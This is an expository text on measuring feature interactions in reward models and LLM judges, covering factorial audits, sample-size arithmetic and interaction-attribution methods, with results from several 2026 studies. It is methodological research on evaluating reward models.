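Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, measured interactions in Jev, one of these typed decision models, while developing a way to correct the scores of automated judges. Jev rated 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. The researchers added instructions to give more or less weight than usual to two properties at once, such as length and formality. They tested all 15 pairs of six properties in all four combinations of "more" and "less". Writing s₊₋ for the score with more weight on property *a* and less on property *b*, they defined the main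 effect of *a* and the interaction as

M = (s₊₊ + s₊₋ − s₋₊ − s₋₋) / 4

I = (s₊₊ − s₊₋ − s₋₊ + s₋₋) / 4

The typical interaction was 0.30 times the size of the typical main effect when the instructions asked for "slightly" more or less weight, and 0.34 times when they left out "slightly". These ratios depend on how the two effects are defined. The earlier examples defined the main effect as the average change in score and the interaction as the full change in that effect. Those definitions double the main effect and quadruple the interaction, so the ratios become 0.60 and 0.68.

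Each instruction also tended to have less effect when paired with another. With the "slightly" wording, its main effect was about 81% of its effect alone, and without that wording it was about 63%. Jev may treat a request to emphasize two things as a weaker request to emphasize each. Because these interactions are between instructions about what to value, while the summaries stayed the same, they are weak evidence about how Jev would score a summary that is both long and formal.

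Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, crossed features of the text itself. GPT-4o acted as a shopping assistant and recommended one of two closely matched headphones. The description of one product could include up to three sales cues: that over 1,000 customers had chosen it, that a store associate recommended it, and that only five were left. A neutral sentence replaced any missing cue, so every description had the same number of added sentences. The experiment tested all eight combinations of cues with six product pairs.

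The researchers raised the price of the product with the cues until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. This increase measures the cues' value, even when GPT-4o would always choose the product at an equal price. In their main tests, six kinds of added text each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. The table gives the interactions among the three cues in percentage points of price.

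| Interaction | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity and recommendation | +2.7 | −2.6 to 7.9 |
| Popularity and low stock | −0.6 | −4.1 to 2.8 |
| Recommendation and low stock | +4.4 | −5.9 to 14.6 |
| All three | −5.7 | −12.7 to 1.3 |

No interaction was statistically significant in either price or log-odds. Buecheler and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with additivity, although six product pairs are too few to rule out moderate interactions. In the main tests, a similar popularity claim was worth 1.3% of the price and a similar low-stock claim 1.6%. The interaction estimates are so uncertain that an interaction could be several times larger than either effect and still fit the data.

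The study also found a much clearer interaction, between a cue and the product. The sentence "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price on headphones but only 1.9% on coffee machines, where a more suitable recommendation was worth 21.6%. The effect was even stronger for Jev. At equal prices, it always chose the headphones recommended by audio experts, and in 144 trials it never chose the coffee machine with that recommendation.

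Popularity, a store associate's advice and low stock can each count in a product's favor regardless of the others, whereas praise from audio experts is relevant only to some products. Confidence is more like the experts' praise, because whether it is a merit depends on whether the answer is right. The additive result for the sales cues therefore may not extend to confidence and correctness. The study had no human shoppers, so it can't show whether people would make the same choices as GPT-4o or Jev.

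Larger datasets provide less direct evidence. Wedgwood and colleagues predicted LLM judges' choices from 32 features. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.61 to 0.67 with features based only on the differences between two answers, and 0.81 to 0.84 with features from a neural network trained to predict the judge's choices. The researchers attribute the gap to nonlinearity, but some of it may come from features that the simpler methods missed, because the network could keep any information about the answers that helped predict the choices.

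The network also received the prompt. Since both answers share the same prompt, it can help predict the winner only through interactions with the answers' features. Wedgwood and colleagues didn't separately measure how much this helped.

### Agreement about the parts but not the whole

People and LLM judges can describe two answers the same way and still prefer different ones. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 LLM judges to compare pairs of answers overall and, separately, on 87 attributes such as warmth and detail. Seven people compared 23 of the pairs overall and on two or three attributes each.

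In one pair, the user says that all their lamps were stolen in the night and asks how the assistant thinks they felt. One answer makes a pun on "delighted", and the other offers sympathy and suggests reporting the theft. All seven people found the pun funnier and the other answer more empathetic. On each point, 19 of the 21 judges agreed and the other two gave no clear verdict. But most people preferred the sympathetic answer overall, while most judges preferred the pun. The table includes two similar cases and leaves out people who expressed no preference.

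| User's message | Attributes on which both groups agreed | People's choice | LLM judges' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddle about stolen lamps | The pun is funnier, the other answer more empathetic | Sympathy, 4 to 2 | Pun, 13 to 8 |
| Greeting to Obi-Wan Kenobi | Playing the part is more creative, the other answer more open about its limitations | Playing the part, 6 to 0 | Admitting to being an AI, 12 to 9 |
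| Plan to see *Batman Begins* | Facts about the film are more informative, the other answer warmer | Friendly reply, 5 to 1 | Facts, 12 to 9 |

These disagreements can arise without an interaction between features. If people add 2 points for empathy and 1 for humor, and judges do the reverse, the two groups choose different answers even though both just add up points. Alternatively, both groups may value humor more when the user is joking, but disagree about whether this user is joking. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could pair the same two kinds of reply with a plainly serious report of a theft. If the groups only weight humor and empathy differently, the gap between their preferences, measured in log-odds, should be the same for the serious message as for the original.

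The evidence for a contrast with people is also weaker than the evidence for agreement about attributes. Cao and colleagues chose nearly all the pairs because models disagreed about them. The judges were almost evenly divided, and a vote of 4 to 2 could easily be chance. On the 21 pairs that divided the models, two people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but on only 57.6% of overall choices. For such pairs, a reward model should predict how people's opinions divide, because no single verdict represents people in general.

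The comparison among LLM judges alone used 50,013 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded two judges that were too sensitive to the order of the answers, judges that preferred different answers still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. Agreement was much lower on some attributes that strongly influence the choice, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Different verdicts on attributes therefore explain some of the disagreement about which answer is better, but not all of it. Even when two judges gave clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they chose different answers 14.5% of the time.

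Cao and colleagues mainly attribute the remaining disagreement to different weights on the attributes. They fitted a weighted sum of attributes to each judge's choices and found that the weights were stable for each judge but differed between judges. Refitting the weights to the preferences or correct answers in the original datasets raised the judges' average accuracy on those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. The judges' verdicts on the attributes stayed the same, so a developer can correct some of a judge's errors without retraining it.

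Fine-tuning on all the available labels did better than new weights by 1.4 to 3.5 points for three of the four judges tested. Cao and colleagues suggest that the weighted sum may miss interactions or weights that depend on the question. But fine-tuning can also improve how well a judge detects the attributes or lead it to use features outside the 87, so the difference doesn't measure interactions alone.

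### Assistants that apply a preference in the wrong situation

Remembering a user's preferences is useful only if the assistant also recognizes when they don't apply. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight assistants on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but following the preference is appropriate in only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation they can easily afford it, and in the other they can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn. Following the preference should make an answer better in the first situation and worse in the second, which is a crossover interaction between the situation and the answer.

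People seem to agree about this interaction. Two annotators checked 200 pairs from a revised version of the benchmark and reached 99.25% agreement on whether the preference applied. An assistant that always followed the preference, as it would if it added a fixed value for doing so, would fail every pair.

The researchers tested each assistant in two ways. In the selection test, the assistant chose among four prewritten replies, which is close to what an LLM judge does. In the generation test, it wrote its own answers, and another language model judged whether they used the preference and suited the situation. The table gives the range of results across the eight assistants.

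| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Chose a suitable reply in both situations | 23.6% to 66.4% |
| Wrote a suitable answer in both situations | 3.6% to 18.3% |
| Used the preference in both written answers | 71.0% to 92.0% |

The generation figures leave out pairs where an answer covered both possibilities without committing to one, though some users might find such an answer helpful. The two success rates also use different scoring rules, so their difference doesn't measure how much harder writing is than choosing.

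A more direct comparison is limited to pairs where an assistant chose suitable replies for both situations. When it wrote its own answers for those pairs, it still used the preference both times in 71.8% to 92.2% of cases. For instance, Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending the cheaper coffee when the user couldn't afford anything else, but when it wrote its own answer to the same request, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee later at another shop.

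Lu and colleagues didn't test the reward models behind these assistants, so the reward models may not be the cause. A reward model may score personal touches too highly and so train the assistant to add them everywhere. Or the assistant may focus too much on the list of remembered preferences in its prompt. When the researchers removed the list, the written answers matched the preference much less often. This shows that the list prompts the behavior, but an assistant could have learned to overuse such lists from a reward model that scored the results highly.

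## How errors on combinations can be detected

A developer can check how a reward model handles a combination by measuring the same interaction in both the model's scores and people's choices. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of confident and hesitant answers. Most of the work is choosing which combinations to test and writing answers that differ only in the intended features.

### A factorial audit

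The procedure has six steps:

1. List features that people might care about, both in answers (a confident tone, a factual error, a joke) and in prompts (a medical topic, a distressed user).
2. Label a sample of the preference data and count how many answers have each pair of features. Start with pairs that are rare in the data but likely to occur in use.
3. For each chosen pair, write four answers to the same prompt: one with neither feature, one with each feature alone, and one with both. Do this for many prompts. If one of the features belongs to the prompt, write two versions of the prompt instead.
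4. Score the answers with the reward model, calculate s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀ for each prompt, and average the results.
5. Ask people to choose between answers that differ only in the first feature, both where the second feature is absent and where it is present. Subtract the log-odds in the first case from the log-odds in the second.
6. Subtract people's interaction from the model's.

In the earlier example, a reward model that gives confident wrong answers the additive score of 0 has an interaction of 0, while the interaction for people is −2. The model therefore overrates those answers by 2 points.

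The counts in step 2 need checking by hand. If one answer in 1,000 has both features and an automatic labeler wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about ten in every eleven flagged answers are flagged by mistake. A pair can also be common but uninformative. People choose a hesitant right answer over a confident wrong one 98% of the time. Because that choice is so predictable, it gives about an eleventh as much information about the gap in value as a choice between two wrong answers with different tones.

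In step 6, both interactions must be on the log-odds scale because the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale, as Uri Simonsohn warns on the research methods blog Data Colada. A developer who compared people's choice rates with the model's score gaps could find a disagreement where none exists. The model's scores may also be stretched or compressed relative to people's log-odds, which would change the size of every effect. A reversal is safer evidence because stretching or compressing the scale cannot remove it.

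### What edits to one feature can establish

Many tests of reward models change one feature at a time. For example, making a hesitant right answer confident raises its value from 2 to 3, and making it wrong instead lowers its value from 2 to −1. The additive model above matches people's values for all three answers. It differs only on the confident wrong answer, which combines both changes and so never appears in such a test.

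Averaging over many starting answers doesn't reveal these errors, because a model that valued confidence equally in every answer could show the same average effect. Reporting the effect separately for right and wrong starting answers covers all four combinations of confidence and correctness, but the two groups of answers may also differ in length, topic or difficulty.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more careful single-feature tests. The researchers trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation names a behavior, such as answering the question directly before giving context. A second language model adds the behavior to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. For one reward model, 48.4%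 of the best explainer's proposals passed both checks, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. In a separate test, two LLM judges gave the edits average scores of 9.2 to 9.6 out of 10 for changing the intended behavior and little else.

Passing both checks is good evidence that a behavior affects the model's score in those two answers. It doesn't show whether people agree with the effect or how two behaviors combine. One example suggests that the combined effect can be very different from the sum of the separate effects. A user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The answer explaining that it has none scores 3.609, while the answer saying it has four scores −3.125.

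| Behavior | Added to the wrong answer | Removed from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Briefly explains what the object is | +1.461 | −2.289 |
| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.562 | −0.328 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.734 | −0.688 |

The three additions add 12.8 points in total, but the right answer leads by only 6.7. The three removals lower its score by only 3.3. Perhaps clarifying the context and describing the structure correct the same false claim, so either edit makes the other nearly redundant. But the edits may also differ in strength, and the two answers differ in other ways.

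Adding both the clarification and the description to the wrong answer would help show whether their effects add. If they do, the answer should score about 8.2. If the two edits only correct the same mistake, it should score about 2.6, an interaction of about −5.6. The developer would then ask people to compare the same four answers to find out whether they also consider the second edit redundant.

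The method He and colleagues used to correct biases has a similar gap. They added suspect features, such as more assertive wording, to answers people had rejected, left the preferred answers unchanged, and trained the reward model on the results. One model's accuracy on a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Because the edits added the feature only to rejected answers, the model could learn to penalize assertive wording everywhere, even in correct answers that people prefer because of it. A factorial audit before and after training would detect this.

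### How many judgments an audit needs

Suppose people's ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 and each of the four cells gets 100 ratings. The average for a cell then has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1. The main effect is the average of two cells minus the average of the other two, so its standard error is

√(4 × 0.1²) / 2 = 0.1.

The interaction adds and subtracts all four averages without dividing by 2, so its standard error is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2.

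If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally reliably requires a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.2. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the audit needs 16 times as many ratings, or 1,600 per cell. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). According to an earlier post of the same title (2018), a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about an 11% chance of detecting the interaction with the same sample.

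*Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that* (2019) points out that the comparison depends on how the analyst defines the two effects. Yamamoto and Kuroki, for example, divide both effects by the same number, so the two have equal standard errors. But an interaction that is half the main effect on the definitions used here is only a quarter of it on theirs, so detecting it still takes 16 times as much data as detecting the main effect.

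Large interactions can be detected with far fewer people than small ones. Suppose a two-cell study of 100 people has established that people prefer confidence in right answers, and a developer wants to know whether the preference is weaker in wrong ones. If it is 70% weaker, the four-cell study needs four times as many people per cell, according to Data Colada, or 800 in total. By the same arithmetic, if confidence harms wrong answers as much as it helps right ones, the four-cell study needs only 100 people in total. Reversals, which are usually the worst errors for a reward model to make, therefore take the fewest people to detect.

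The same is true when people make choices instead of giving ratings. An audit needs about 20 choices between right answers and 20 between wrong ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction of −2 between confidence and wrongness. If confidence helped right answers by 1 and wrong ones by 0.5, the audit would need about 300 of each. These figures assume the effect is the same for every prompt. If it varies, collecting more opinions on a few prompts won't help much.

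The number of pairs is the larger problem. Fifty features make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Testing every pair takes 490,000 ratings at 400 per pair, or 7.8 million at 6,400 per pair. If no pair had an interaction, about 61 pairs would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. There are also 19,600 combinations of three features. Developers could save ratings by varying many features at once, so that each rating counts toward many pairs, but an answer with 25 randomly chosen features would rarely read like a real one.

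### Finding interactions in the model's scores

Since scoring an answer costs much less than asking people about it, a developer can use the model's scores to narrow the list of combinations to test with people. This works best for interactions that appear in the model's scores but not in people's judgments. It misses the reverse case, because the model's scores then look additive.

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from the paths of visitors to a museum gallery and searches those rewards for interactions. The features are the visitor's distances from 13 exhibits. For a pair of exhibits, the researchers vary both distances, keep every other feature at its median, and fit the reward as closely as possible with a sum of two effects, one for each distance. The residual, the part of the reward that no such sum can reproduce, is evidence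 of an interaction.

They then reduced each pair to a single number, the mixed second difference. With R for the reward and both distances scaled from 0 to 1, it is

R(0.9, 0.9) − R(0.9, 0.1) − R(0.1, 0.9) + R(0.1, 0.1).

The same formula gives the interaction between two yes-or-no features. Because it uses only the four corners, it can miss an interaction that occurs only at moderate values. It also misses any interaction that appears only in unusual contexts, because the other features stay at their medians.

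Some of the interactions came from the formula the researchers chose. Their hyperbolic reward depends on a curved distance that always mixes the features, while two of the rewards they compared it with are additive by construction. To check that the interactions reflected behavior, they tested whether the same visitors tended to approach both exhibits in pairs with larger second differences. The correlation was 0.52 across the 78 pairs. An ordinary significance test gave a p-value of about one in a million, but that test treats the pairs as independent, and each exhibit belongs to 12 of them. Shuffling the exhibit labels to account for this gave a p-value of 0.0026. In an audit of 50 features, each feature belongs to 49 pairs, so one badly written feature could produce dozens of apparent discoveries.

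Interaction-attribution methods don't need a list of features. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, treat the words or sentences of one text as its features, hide different subsets of them, and record how the model's output changes. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score one word at a time credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, while SPEX identifies the two words as an interaction. It represents the output as

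f(m) = Σ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k),

where m records which parts are visible, k is a set of parts, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts the visible parts in k. For a text with two parts, the coefficient F for both together is the second difference divided by 4.

A text with n parts has 2ⁿ possible masks, far too many to test. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and uses an error-correcting code to choose masks so that the outputs identify those coefficients. A text with 1,000 parts has nearly 500,000 pairs but needs roughly 38,000 masked copies by the researchers' formula. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a later version, is designed to need fewer copies.

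In one test, GPT-4o mini read a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. When asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, it wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

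A developer could apply SPEX to a reward model's score for one answer, hiding parts of the answer to see how they jointly affect the score. But hiding a wrong date removes the claim instead of correcting it, so the method can't compare a confident false claim with a confident true one. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can also fail when many interactions matter at once.

### Disagreement among models

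Another way to narrow the list is to calculate the same second differences with several reward models and test the pairs on which they disagree most. If models fit the known preferences equally well but disagree about a combination, at least one must be wrong, unless they learned from people with different tastes. Comparing second differences instead of raw scores avoids apparent disagreements caused by the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

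This method can't detect an error that all the models share. Under Lippl and Stachenfeld's assumptions, every model trained without confident wrong answers gives such answers roughly the additive score, so the models' scores are similar but don't match people's judgments. Using models with different preference data or different pretrained networks reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The answers on which models disagree may also be ones on which people disagree, as happened when Cao and colleagues selected answers that divided LLM judges.

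### Scientific regret minimization

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to find what a simple model of human judgment leaves out. They looked for the cases where the simple model's predictions were furthest from those of a network trained on the same data, because a better model could have avoided those errors. The cases where the simple model's predictions are furthest from the data are less useful, because many of the largest errors in a large dataset are noise.

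Write f for the true pattern in people's judgments, g for the simple model, f̂ for the network and σ² for the variance of the noise. The average squared gap between the data and the simple model is the average of (f − g)² plus σ². The average squared gap between the network and the simple model is the average of

(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)².

If the last two terms together average less than σ², the network is more accurate than the data. This becomes true with enough data, because the network's errors shrink.

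They tested the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. They used a subset of about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model added up a value for each character, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, and the network predicted 76.8%.

The largest gap between the simple model and the data came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. This was probably a data error, because only 11% to 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas. The largest gaps between the simple model and the network were more useful, and involved people crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. The simple model's two penalties together outweighed the extra value of a human, but participants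 mostly saved the human. The researchers added a rule that favors humans over animals, then repeated the process. After four rounds, the model matched the network's accuracy, and its rules were still readable.

Three of the patterns they found were interactions, which they tested in new experiments with about 2,000 people. In one, the preference for humans over animals was weaker when the human was a criminal. When the human was crossing legally in the car's path, 89% of people saved an ordinary man rather than a dog, but only 65% saved a criminal. In another, a missing crossing signal counted against a man or a large person in the car's path almost as much as crossing illegally did, but less against a woman or an athlete. All 18 predicted differences for criminals were significant, as were all four for crossing signals and three of the four for the third pattern, which concerned children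 crossing illegally.

For comparison, the researchers also built a model by starting with every interaction of two or three inputs and removing those that weren't significant. It did worse than their own model did after a single round. The rule about humans and animals depends on which of 20 kinds of character are present, so no product of two or three inputs can express it. Recognizing a new feature was the useful step, and the same may be true for the stories that Spangher and colleagues studied.

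Developers could use a reward model as the network and an additive model of the same preferences as the simple model. Large gaps would suggest which features interact in people's judgments, at least where the data are plentiful. But the method depends on the network being right. For a confident wrong answer that the data omit, f is −2 while f̂ and g are both 0, and the formula gives 4 − 8 + 4 = 0, so the largest error in the example produces no gap. To find such errors, a developer has to use interactions learned from common combinations to guess which rare combinations might have similar interactions, and then ask people about those rare combinations.

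### Edits that change more than one feature

An audit that relies on edited answers can mislead if the edits change more than the intended feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that when GPT-4o rewrites a text to change one feature, it nearly always corrects the typos too. In one example, a film review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6. The increase may have come from corrected typos, so it doesn't show that the reward model dislikes reviews that begin with a vowel.

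The researchers' solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the initial vowel but leaves the typos corrected, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, as expected. The researchers then added typos to more and more of the words in reviews beginning with a vowel. Estimates that compared each original with one rewrite became increasingly wrong, while the double-rewrite estimates stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

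The same mistake can create a false interaction in a factorial audit. Suppose a developer keeps the original answer for the cell with neither feature and uses a language model to write the other three, and suppose each rewrite adds *q* points through better spelling and formatting. The measured interaction is

(s₁₁ + q) − (s₁₀ + q) − (s₀₁ + q) + s₀₀,

which is the true interaction minus *q*. With the 2 points from the film review, a perfectly additive model would appear to have an interaction of −2. Rewriting the original answer too, without changing either feature, adds *q* to the fourth cell and removes the bias.

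This correction works only if the polish is worth the same in every cell. Reber and colleagues similarly assume, in proving that their estimates are unbiased, that the side effects of rewriting don't interact with the other features in the reward. If good spelling makes a wrong answer more persuasive, for example, the bias remains. People should therefore check a sample of the edited answers for unintended changes, and the developer should repeat the audit with a different rewriter.

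RATE can also hint at interactions, because it separately estimates a feature's effect in answers that have it and in answers that don't. Suppose 90% of the confident answers in a dataset are right but only 50% of the hesitant ones are. With the values from the earlier example, the average effect of confidence is 0.8 for the confident answers and 0 for the hesitant ones. This difference is a reason to look for a cause, though it doesn't identify correctness as that cause.

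### Features that people don't perceive

An edit can change exactly what the developer intended and still not change what readers notice. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who had stated how much they cared about seven attributes of AI answers, such as being factual or safe, and then rated 29,347 answers. The data come from the public PRISM collection, which is unrelated to Yamamoto and Kuroki's method of the same name. The researchers calculated a measure of each attribute from the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factual content.

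Only two of the seven measures clearly tracked the perceptions they were meant to capture. People found longer answers more factual, but the density of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed to them.

This affected the researchers' test for an interaction, meaning whether people who prioritize an attribute also reward it more in their ratings. The average interaction was 0.00 with the text measures. When they instead used other participants' perceptions of the language model that wrote the answer, it was 0.85 rating points (standard error 0.23). A developer relying on the text measures would have concluded that stated priorities don't affect ratings. Auditors can avoid this mistake by having a separate group of people judge whether each answer has the intended features.

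Factual errors are a special case, because readers often miss them. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. If participants in an audit miss an error, they may prefer the confident wrong answer, and a reward model that does the same will appear correct. The developer has to decide whether the model should match people's first impressions or their opinions after someone has pointed out the error, and tell participants about errors only in the second case.

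The study also found that the relationship between an answer's length and its score depended on the prompt. Each standard deviation of extra length in an answer was associated with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale. This effect was 1.38 points larger for each standard deviation of extra length in the prompt, and 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics. An audit that used only short, uncontroversial prompts would underestimate how much people like longer answers to long or controversial prompts.

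### Raters with different tastes

Pooling raters with different tastes can make an interaction appear when no rater has one. Suppose half of raters value a joke at 2 and an informal tone at 2, the other half care about neither, and each rater's values for the two features add. When raters compare each answer with a plain one, they choose an answer with only one of the features 69% of the time and an answer with both 74% of the time. In log-odds, these rates are 0.80 for each feature alone and 1.05 for both, so the features seem to have an interaction of 1.05 − 0.80 − 0.80 = −0.55.

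The comparisons in step 5 of the audit avoid this problem. Adding a joke is worth 2 to the first group and 0 to the second whatever the tone, so raters choose the joke 69% of the time with either tone, and the interaction is 0. This holds only if the same mix of people makes both comparisons. If doctors judge the medical answers and hobbyists judge the cooking answers, a difference between doctors and hobbyists will look like an interaction with the topic.

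The problem also affects the reward model itself. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley-Terry training produces a Borda count when preferences depend on something the model can't observe, such as who is judging. A Borda count ranks each option by how well it does on average against all the others, so a model's apparent interactions can depend on which answers people compared.

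Pooling people's judgments can also hide interactions. If half of people have an interaction of +2 and half have −2, the average is close to 0, and a model with no interaction will match the average but be wrong about everyone. If each person makes both comparisons, a developer can count how many people lean in each direction, as Birnbaum did with his 195 students. Estimating each person's preferences precisely takes much more data. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people valued length, but most participants had six conversations or fewer, and using personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

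A developer can test an audit on simulated people before paying real ones. Nowak did this for a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be allocated, using 104 million simulated responses from a population whose preferences he had set in advance. The model ranked the criteria by importance in exactly the right order, but it only partly identified the hidden groups of people, scoring 0.67 where 1 is a perfect match. For a reward model, the developer could simulate raters with an interaction of −2 between confidence and wrongness, remove the confident wrong answers from the training data, and check that the audit finds the resulting error. Repeating the test with two groups of purely additive raters would show whether the audit reports interactions that aren't there.
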